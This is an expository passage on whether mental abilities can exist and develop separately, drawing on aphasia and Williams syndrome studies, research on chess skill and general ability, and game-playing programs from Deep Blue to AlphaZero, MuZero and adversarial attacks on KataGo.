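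Suppose one patient can do arithmetic but cannot converse, and a second can converse but cannot do arithmetic. Damage to a single pool of mental resources could explain the first patient if conversation needs more of the pool than arithmetic does, but then it could not explain the second. Each ability must therefore depend on something that the other can do without. This is why neuropsychologists look for such pairs of patients, which they call double dissociations.

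The two abilities may still have much in common. In the earlier example based on Thomson's theory, A and B share half their parts, yet they could show a perfect double dissociation, because damage to elements that only one of them uses could disable that one alone.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often a stroke. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) reports tests of three men with aphasia who had large injuries on the left side of the brain and severely impaired grammar. All three could still do basic arithmetic. They also solved problems with brackets, where the order of the steps depends on the structure of the expression, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on its structure.

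Later work extended the finding beyond arithmetic. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the brain's language network. Neither could name any picture aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only two out of 60. Yet both did nearly as well as people without brain damage when judging whether a pictured event was plausible. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied logic, also with two stroke patients, as MIT's *Separating logic and language* describes. They concluded that people do not reason in natural language, based on evidence from both induction (working out a rule from examples) and deduction (judging whether a conclusion follows).

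Other researchers doubt that these patients have lost enough language to settle the matter. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) argues that many well-known cases are people who have lost grammar but still understand single words and may still have some inner speech. Patients who cannot produce meaningful language or match a word to a picture would be a better test, and the paper reports that they reason poorly. This objection applies to S.A. and P.R., who both scored well when matching words to pictures.

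*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (2021) reviews studies of larger groups by Baldo and co-workers, who found that stroke patients with worse naming and comprehension also did worse at Raven's matrices and at sorting cards by a changing rule. This correlation is compatible with the individual cases, because large strokes may damage both language areas and nearby areas needed for reasoning, and even if inner speech normally helps people solve puzzles, some can manage without it. The individual cases show that an adult can reason without being able to form sentences, but not whether an adult could reason without word meanings.

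### Damage that lowers problem-solving

A double dissociation would also require patients who keep their language but lose their ability to reason. Studies of the multiple-demand network come close to finding such patients. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave this name to a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task.

Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, studied 80 patients with localised brain damage. They used visual puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They estimated each patient's ability before the injury from how well the patient read irregularly spelled words, a skill that brain damage often spares. Damage to each of the three main areas of the frontal and parietal network predicted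 a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage elsewhere did not, so the location of the damage mattered more than the amount.

Some of the same researchers, with Evelina Fedorenko, compared this network with the language network in *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system* (2018). Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, while damage to the language network predicted poorer verbal fluency, which is how many words of a given kind a person can produce in a short time. This double dissociation across a group of patients makes it less likely that both deficits simply reflect the size of the injury.

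These results help explain how human abilities can be both correlated and separable. People can lose language and keep much of their reasoning, but damage to regions that serve many demanding tasks should lower performance on all of them. That resembles process overlap theory, in which attention and other executive processes limit many abilities at once. Even reasoning may have separate parts. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that in the brain-imaging part of Kean and colleagues' study, the multiple-demand network was active during induction but did not seem to take part in deduction. Brain activity alone cannot show that a region is necessary, so this result needs to be confirmed in patients with damage to that network.

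IQ can be a misleading measure of what survives a brain injury. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) described three patients with frontal damage who still had superior scores on a conventional IQ test but scored more than 20 points lower on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Conventional tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which these patients had acquired before their injuries. Their cases show that knowledge can outlast some of the problem-solving ability a person had while acquiring it, but not that anyone could acquire the same knowledge without that ability.

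### Williams syndrome and the development of separate abilities

Conditions present from birth seem to avoid this difficulty. Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. Most people with it have an intellectual disability, but they often speak fluently and recognise faces well. Their spatial skills are usually very poor. In a demonstration by Ursula Bellugi and colleagues, a teenager with the syndrome described an elephant in rich detail but drew it as scattered, disconnected parts.

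Some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, contrast this profile, which seems to show language without general intelligence, with that of children who have serious trouble with grammar despite normal nonverbal intelligence. Both conditions have genetic causes. On this reading, genes build language and general intelligence as separate modules, and a genetic fault can damage either one while the other develops normally. If that were right, the human brain would show that abilities can be built separately as well as exist separately.

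Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, disputed that an adult's profile of abilities shows how those abilities developed. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), she argued that the infant brain has only broad biases and that its specialised parts emerge gradually as it develops. A missing gene can slightly alter the whole brain from the start. The effects may then become large in one ability and barely visible in another, so an ability that looks spared may also have developed unusually.

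In Williams syndrome, an ability that tests as normal or looks strong may still be impaired or work differently. Language is good compared with the same person's spatial skills, but it usually begins late, and difficulties with complex grammar remain. People with the syndrome can score in the normal range on face recognition tests while relying more than others do on single features, such as the eyes or mouth, and less on the arrangement of the whole face.

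The profile of abilities in Williams syndrome also changes with age. In *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders*, Paterson, Brown and colleagues (1999), a team that included Karmiloff-Smith, tested very young children with the syndrome. The children did well at telling small numbers of objects apart and poorly on language, whereas adults with the syndrome do poorly with numbers and well with language. The children's results are evidence against the idea that the number module is faulty and the language module intact from birth, which the adult profile alone might suggest.

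A defender of innate modules can reply that a module may mature late, as teeth do, so weak language in infancy does not prove that the language module was faulty. They can also reply that infants and adults take different tests, and that looking longer at a new number of dots is very different from doing arithmetic. Karmiloff-Smith's objection still holds, because it requires only that an adult profile be compatible with more than one history of development, not that modules be absent at birth.

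### Losing an ability and never having built it

Human abilities separate most when one of them is narrow and follows regular patterns. Someone who needs help with daily life can be highly skilled at music, art or calendar calculation. Adults who lose grammar can still do arithmetic and some kinds of logical reasoning, and adults who become worse at solving new problems can keep their vocabulary. Savant skills are less separate from memory, and the many tasks that depend on the brain's multiple-demand network are less separate from one another.

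Most of the clearest cases, though, are adults who developed normally before an injury. *Agrammatic but numerate* limits its conclusion to "the mature cognitive system" for this reason. The men in that study had learned arithmetic at school from teachers who explained it in words. Their results show that an adult brain can do arithmetic without grammar, but not that a child could learn arithmetic without grammar.

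An adult can still understand false beliefs after losing most of their grammar. In a standard test of this ability, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The person taking the test has to predict where the character will look for it. *Evidence for cognition without grammar* (Varley and Siegal, 2000) describes a man with severe aphasia who could pass tests of this kind.

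Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, studied deaf people in Nicaragua, where a shared sign language emerged only after schools for deaf children opened in the late 1970s. The first generation of signers grew up with an early form of the language that had few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults, they did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers who had learned a richer form. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of those signs and did better on the tests. The groups were small, and social contact may also have helped the older signers. Still, the simplest reading is that language helps people develop an understanding of false beliefs, which can then remain after they lose much of that language.

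Ability A may need ability B only while A is developing. In that case, an adult who loses B will keep A, but an attempt to build A without B will fail or need a substitute for B's help. Evidence from injury therefore mainly helps show whether abilities can exist or be lost separately. Showing that they can be built separately requires evidence from learners who never had the other ability. Among people, such learners are rare and seldom lack only one ability.

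## How can a machine master chess and nothing else, when people cannot?

Machines with only one ability are common, but people who have one ability and never had the others are rare. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no language or eyesight, and a person had to move the pieces for it. Yet some of the people who had thought hardest about chess machines had expected a program to need a general mind to play that well.

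### The expectation that chess needs a general mind

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. As Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Shannon chose chess because its moves and goal are precise, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He argued that because people generally believe chess takes thinking, a good chess program would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

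In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty years.

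In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players" but "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", which means to stop following a set of rules and look at them from outside, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

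This prediction rules out a machine that masters only chess, so one such machine would refute it. Hofstadter gave it up in February 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match. Kasparov won that month's match four games to two, as Horgan notes in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, but Deep Blue won the first game. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one could play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He now believed that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul.

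The 1979 prediction was reasonable at the time, since every strong chess player anyone had met was a person who could also discuss poetry.

### How much general ability helps a human player

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined 19 studies of 1,779 people. Some studies measured chess skill by tournament rating and others by a test, such as choosing the best move in a position. The last three rows of the table sort the same mental tests by content.

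| What the mental tests measured | Average correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar problems (fluid reasoning) | 0.24 |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | 0.22 |
| Short-term and working memory | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability | 0.13 |

The correlations in the first four rows average 0.24, so a typical broad ability accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in chess skill. A correction under the same title, by Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018), fixed a statistical error and lowered this average to 0.22. The correlations with acquired knowledge and processing speed were no longer statistically significant, while those with fluid reasoning and memory remained significant.

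Full IQ tests gave a correlation of 0.10, which was not significant. But this figure came from only six results, one of them a correlation of −0.51 in a small elite group. Without that group, it would have been 0.24.

Fluid reasoning seemed to matter more for beginners. It correlated with chess skill at 0.32 in groups with an average age under 18 and at 0.11 in adult groups. Unranked and ranked players showed a similar gap, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.14. Perhaps general ability helps people learn the game and matters less once they have practised for years. Burgoyne and colleagues warn against relying on these differences. The ranked players had similar ratings, which lowers the correlation. All the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the data cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of skill.

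Chess players also score higher than non-players in overall cognitive ability, by half a standard deviation according to Sala and Gobet (2017) in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* If scores follow a bell curve, the average player does better than about 69 percent of non-players.

The gap can be larger on tasks that resemble chess. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age. In one task, participants planned how to move balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The players solved 98 percent of these problems and the students 72 percent. On arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the players got 69 percent right and the students 25 percent. The study can't show whether chess taught the players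 to plan and to check their first thoughts, or people who already did so were more likely to become strong players.

Human chess may depend heavily on general ability despite the weak correlations, because correlations don't reflect abilities that everyone in a study has. Everyone in the 19 studies could presumably see a board and understand an explanation of the rules. Even savants, whose skills can far exceed their other abilities, seem to rely on memory and some reasoning.

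### What a master has learned

Much of a chess master's skill consists of stored patterns. Masters remember tens of thousands of "chunks", which are meaningful arrangements of a few pieces. According to the theory that Campitelli and colleagues describe, players also store larger patterns, called templates, with slots for details that vary. Each pattern is linked to moves that usually work well there. When a familiar pattern appears on the board, a promising move comes to mind. The player imagines making the move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and continues from there. In one study, a grandmaster could look 40 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player).

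Chess knowledge is of little use elsewhere. A pupil who can spot a weak pawn formation is no better prepared to add fractions. In the early twentieth century, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning transfers between two activities only to the extent that the activities share elements. If they were right, chess lessons should do little to improve a pupil's mathematics.

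Early experiments don't establish that chess lessons improve children's other abilities. When Sala and Gobet combined the results, children who took chess lessons had gained 0.34 standard deviations more than other children on cognitive and school tests. But in almost every experiment the other children had carried on as usual, so the extra gain could have come from the excitement of a new activity or from teachers' expectations. Only one experiment gave the comparison group a different new activity, and there the chess group's advantage was 0.10 standard deviations.

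Research on other kinds of training suggests that the measured benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. Music lessons gave children an advantage of 0.25 over those who did nothing new, but only 0.03 over those who had another activity. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. The memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by more than 0.4 standard deviations, so the children had learned something, but the benefit was small outside memory tasks.

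*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments in Italian primary schools. In the first, 233 pupils had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts, or only their normal lessons. On a test of six mathematics problems, the average scores, adjusted for age and earlier scores, were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for normal lessons. These differences were not statistically significant.

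In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. Each condition had only one class, so the result is weak evidence about Go, but it does not support the idea that chess teaches mathematics.

The same paper describes a much larger British trial by other researchers. About 1,900 pupils aged nine and ten received 25 to 30 hours of chess lessons, and a similar number received none. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy.

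None of these children studied chess for the thousands of hours that a master does, so the trials don't show what a lifetime of chess might do. But the simplest explanation of the half-standard-deviation gap is that people with higher general ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. People can therefore add chess skill to a general mind without changing the rest of it much, but no person has shown that the skill can exist without a general mind.

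### How a program chooses a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess with no understanding at all by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game, then working backwards from the final positions to find the best move. Like the table of medical answers imagined earlier, this player can't be built in practice, because there are far too many continuations to list. Ensmenger assumes a game of 84 plies with 38 legal moves at each, which gives 38⁸⁴ lines of play, or roughly 10¹³³.

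Practical programs look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning in the positions they reach. They make this estimate with a formula called the evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a queen where Black has a rook and a knight, the score is 9 − 8 = +1. Better functions also give points for things like a safe king.

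Suppose the program is playing White and has three possible moves, A, B and C. Black has three possible replies to each, so there are nine positions to evaluate:

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −3 | +9 | +5 | −3 |
| C | +3 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Move B could lead to the highest score, +9, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −3. The program should assume that Black will pick the lowest score in each row, so it chooses the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A. This rule is called minimax, because one side minimises the score and the other maximises it. In a deeper search, the program applies the rule at every level, starting from the last positions and working back to the current one.

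Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. After examining all of row A, the program can be sure of at least +1. In row B, the first reply gives −3, so B cannot be worth more than −3, and the program can skip the other two replies. In row C, the first reply gives +3, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives 0, so the program can skip the third. It evaluates six positions instead of nine. The method is named after two limits that the program updates as it searches, alpha (the score it can already guarantee itself) and beta (the score to which the opponent can already hold it). Several researchers invented it independently, including Newell and Simon, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.

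The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the replies. If it always tried Black's best reply first, it would need only five evaluations in the example. The benefit grows quickly with depth. With 35 legal moves at each ply, a full search of 12 plies would reach 35¹² positions, and a machine that evaluated 200 million a second would need more than 500 years. With alpha-beta pruning and perfect ordering, it would evaluate only about 2 × 35⁶ positions, which would take 18 seconds. Real programs never order moves perfectly, since they would have to know the answer in advance, but good rules of thumb help a lot.

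### Deep Blue

Deep Blue applied these methods on a very large scale. It grew out of Deep Thought, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu designed as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. IBM attached hundreds of purpose-built chess processors to one of its large computers, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games, with each side getting half a point for a draw.

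Speed was only part of the explanation. The philosopher van Gelder (1997) stresses in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* how much human chess knowledge the software contained. The team spent years refining the software's rules of thumb with the help of an international grandmaster, and had records of almost every match Kasparov had played in the previous twenty years.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis took a different view after the 1996 match, writing in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue "knows astonishingly little about chess". It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one. The two descriptions can both be true, because the designers had turned their chess knowledge into numbers and rules for choosing moves, and nothing in the machine could use that knowledge for any other purpose. Deep Blue could therefore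 play chess without being able to answer a beginner's questions about it, which is a finer separation of abilities than its critics usually noticed.

### Why chess allowed this shortcut

This approach worked because the rules of chess are fixed and nothing outside the board affects which moves are legal or who has won. Van Gelder contrasts this with conversation, where a good reply to "How are you doing?" depends on who asked, where, and in what tone of voice.

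Both players can also see the whole position. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue's achievement partly for this reason, telling the New York Times that chess, unlike football or war, offers perfect information. If some pieces were hidden, a program would have to search from every arrangement consistent with the visible pieces.

A program can also simulate chess exactly. When it tries a move in memory, it gets the same position that the move would produce on the board. Few other activities allow this. If a model of a business negotiation predicted each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get a sequence of 12 steps right only 54 percent of the time. Searching deeper with such a model might mean planning for events that will never happen.

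Finally, a game of chess has a definite result, so programmers can test a change to the evaluation function by playing the new version against the old one and counting the wins. Legal advice or a plan for a new school is much harder to score.

These features are not quite enough, because the number of legal moves matters too. Go also has clear rules and no hidden information, but a player may have up to 361 moves to choose from, and the methods that beat Kasparov produced only weak Go programs. Later programs such as AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against themselves and learning to judge positions.

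Deep Blue's example therefore applies best to tasks with these features, such as other board games with fewer moves. It is much weaker evidence that engineers could build a superhuman negotiator the same way.

### McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies

In the 1960s, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. Chess was meant to be a simple, convenient test case that would teach researchers about intelligence in general. McCarthy thought the competition to win tournaments had spoiled this plan. *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy's review in Science, compares computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science," McCarthy wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

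The complaint concerned methods that people use and chess programmers had dropped. One is forward pruning, which means rejecting unpromising moves without examining them. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, which skips only moves that cannot affect the result, forward pruning relies on judgement and may discard the best move. Early programs made this mistake, so from about 1969 programmers relied on examining every move (though McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its search). Programmers also gave up reasoning by analogy, in which a move that failed in one position counts against similar moves in similar positions. And programs did not divide a position into parts, as people do when they think about the king's side and the queen's side separately.

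McCarthy proposed a test of the last of these differences. On a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide, people would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they would break the problem into parts. A program like Deep Blue would face so many legal moves that it could not search deeply.

McCarthy's *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) compares how people and chess programs solve a real endgame. White needs to walk the king around a group of pawns and capture one of them. A person sees that Black's king can't interfere, because it has to stay on one of eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. The player can ignore Black's exact moves within those squares. Chess programs found the solution in 3 to 20 seconds by searching through the individual moves. If White's king had started farther away, the solution would have taken more moves, but a person would have found the problem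 no harder.

People solve the endgame with methods that also work outside chess, such as forming a plan and ignoring details that don't affect it. Programmers got the same moves without those methods, which is largely why the result was so narrow. To remedy this, McCarthy suggested holding tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. Chess programs might then have needed some of the general methods that Hofstadter expected, but only because of the limit.

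Davis defended Hofstadter on related grounds, arguing that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses, which is close to what Hofstadter meant by jumping out of the system. Davis accepted that future programs might beat even players who did this. The 1997 match nearly showed that they could, and today's engines clearly can. General reasoning can help a chess player, but a program can make up for lacking it with enough search and a good evaluation function.

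### McDermott's "little bit" of intelligence

Critics of Deep Blue often conflated two objections, that it could do only one thing and that it did this mindlessly. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, accepted the first and rejected the second. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that Deep Blue deserved little credit for intelligence because intelligence requires breadth, and it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he argued that searching "blindly" through millions of possibilities proved nothing, because any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into steps that are not intelligent, just as a brain that understands chess is made of neurons that don't.

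McDermott also doubted that people know how they choose their moves. Suppose a grandmaster's skill came mainly from comparing the current position with 10,000 familiar ones. The comparison would happen outside awareness, so the right move would seem to "just occur" to the player, and onlookers would call it insight. If a computer made the same 10,000 comparisons, people would call the process mechanical because they could read the program.

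Hofstadter and McDermott both compared chess machines to aircraft, but they disagreed about whether to call what Deep Blue did thinking. For Hofstadter, thinking was like flapping wings, one way of getting into the air, and Deep Blue used another. McDermott thought that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies, and he called the machine "a little bit" intelligent. They agreed about what it could do, and both views are compatible with chess ability existing separately. Champion-level chess requires no thought if Hofstadter was right, and if McDermott was right it requires only a little thought about one subject, which can exist without the rest.

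Van Gelder reached a similar conclusion but distinguished between kinds of intelligence. Chess and formal logic call for formal intelligence, while conversation and shopping call for common sense, and having one does not automatically provide the other. Most people are the opposite of Deep Blue, with plenty of common sense but little skill at chess. Deep Blue and people together form a double dissociation, but a weaker one than a pair of patients would, because the machine and the people work so differently. It does not show that the two abilities are separate in the human brain.

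### Was the generality absent, or in the engineers?

The French computer scientist François Chollet gave a different reason for not calling a chess program intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. They can use their own knowledge to write the solution into the program, or let the system practise on so many examples that it rarely meets anything new. Either way, the score measures how good the system is at the task, not how well it would cope with an unfamiliar one.

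Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The full definition uses the mathematics of information, but the idea is roughly a ratio:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" means how far the test situations differ from anything the system or its developers have prepared for. Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating. One contains 5,000 rules that experts wrote over ten years, while the other started with only the rules of the game and played 100 practice games. They have the same chess capability, but the second started with far less knowledge and learned far more, so it would score much higher on Chollet's measure for this task. To count as generally intelligent, it would have to learn many other tasks as efficiently.

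By this measure, Deep Blue would score very low, because people discovered which features of a position matter, chose the search method and designed the processors. The imaginary table of medical answers is the extreme case, since all its skill would come from whoever wrote the answers.

Developers have built skill in this way outside games too. McCarthy describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that used rules from medical experts to diagnose bacterial infections proficiently. It had no information about what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is. Nobody could tell it that a patient had died the day before and ask what to do for today's patient with the same symptoms, a question the experts who supplied its rules could have answered at once.

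The engineers who built Deep Blue used general abilities to do so. This does not weaken the case that chess skill can exist separately from general ability, because the finished machine did not contain those abilities or need to consult the engineers during a game. It would still have produced strong moves if they had all gone home.

IBM built Deep Blue's narrow capability with what van Gelder estimates was millions of dollars and dozens of expert-years. It could do so only because general minds had already worked out how to play chess well and how to reduce that to a calculation. This limits what Deep Blue shows about building capabilities separately. When nobody understands a task well enough to write down a method, engineers can't build the capability this way and need either a system that learns or a new idea.

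People also owe part of their chess skill to evolution, which shaped the human brain over millions of years, and to the books and coaches that pass on centuries of discoveries. But unlike a chess machine, a grandmaster can use the same memory and perception that stored tens of thousands of chess patterns to learn faces, recipes or the streets of a new town. People have these general abilities before their first chess lesson and can't learn chess without them, which is why nobody masters chess and nothing else.

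Deep Blue's engineers gave it chess knowledge that people had learned, but not the abilities those people had used to learn it. It could not play draughts, a simpler game on the same board. To add draughts, the engineers could have reused minimax and alpha-beta pruning, but they would have needed a new evaluation function and new processors.

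## Did later game-playing systems become more general?

Deep Blue's methods failed at Go largely because nobody could write a good function for evaluating Go positions. Between 2016 and 2019, the London laboratory DeepMind built four programs that learned to evaluate positions instead. Each needed less human knowledge than the one before, and the last two mastered several games.

"General" can describe either a learning method that can produce strong players of many games or a trained player that can play many games itself. A general method may still produce players that can each play only one game.

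### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It chose moves with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. DeepMind first trained the networks to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved them by having AlphaGo play against itself.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It began with random moves, and after three days of playing itself it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. It still relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, which let it turn each position it learned from into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry, since pawns only move forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017)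 describes AlphaZero, which therefore didn't use this trick and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings.

| System | Human games | Rules of the game | What it mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Learned from them first | Built in | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Built in, with the board's symmetries | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Built in | Go, chess, shogi |
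| MuZero (2019) | None | Not supplied | Go, chess, shogi, many Atari video games |

### How a network learns from playing itself

AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives each move a probability *p*. It also estimates the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays out a line of moves in memory. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has tried less often.
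2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there. The program adds this estimate to its record for every move in the line.
3. After hundreds of lines, the program works out what share of them began with each possible move. It uses these shares, called π, to choose its actual move.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1.
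5. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The first three steps are a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The last step reduces a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the estimated result. The second, summed over the possible moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large, and the constant *c* sets how strongly it does so.

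Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search devotes 25, 70 and 5 percent of its lines to them. The second term is then 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares, at 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the network had estimated the result at 0.2 and the program went on to win, the first term would be 0.64, and training would raise the estimate.

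The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and a stronger network makes the next search stronger too. Unlike Deep Blue's engineers, the system's designers don't need to know what good play looks like.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion engine Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. It won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network steered the search towards promising moves.

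AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to simulate future moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part uses those numbers and a possible move to predict the next set of numbers and any points scored. A third part uses the numbers to predict good moves and the eventual result. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as these predictions are accurate.

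MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

MuZero still needed an enormous amount of practice. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. Computers got through them in 12 hours, but nobody can speed up surgery or diplomacy in the same way. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731.

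### One method, a separate network for each game

Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" of AlphaZero for each game. The three networks had the same design but learned different weights, and each had inputs and outputs laid out for its own board. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, calls AlphaZero "a more versatile AI system". That is true of the training method, but each network it produced was built to play only one game.

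AlphaZero is stronger evidence than Deep Blue that engineers can build capabilities separately. The same training method produced three superhuman players, each within a day. Each could play only its own game, and no expert had to explain how to play well. This evidence applies to tasks that a computer can simulate quickly and score exactly.

### One network for many games

Researchers have also trained a single network on many games at once, with mixed results. DeepMind's IMPALA (2018) did better on 30 tasks in similar three-dimensional worlds when one network learned them all than when separate networks learned one each. On the 57 Atari games, separate networks did better, reaching a median score of 192 on the human scale, while a single network reached about 60, partly because games with large point totals dominated its training. Later work rescaled the points and raised the single network's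 median to about 110.

The three-dimensional tasks shared controls and had similar scenery, while the Atari games had little in common on screen. The results therefore fit Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that learning transfers between activities that share elements.

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, went beyond games. One network played Atari, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, it scored at least half as well as the expert it had learned to imitate. Most of those experts were programs that DeepMind had already trained, each on a single task. Gato's earlier training helped it learn some new tasks, but not Boxing, an Atari game it hadn't trained on.

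### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A narrow player can have gaps even in its one skill. KataGo is a free Go program that uses methods like AlphaGo Zero's and plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to defeat it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses all the stones in it.

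The attack can work even when KataGo searches up to ten million lines before each move. One of the researchers, the strong amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned it and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Further training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes how KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training while researchers kept adapting the attacker. One new attacker won 65 percent of its games against a retrained KataGo. The developer then added positions from that attacker, but the next one still won 56 percent of its games, with KataGo searching 65,536 lines per move. According to the paper, the ring positions are "all easy for a human to navigate correctly".

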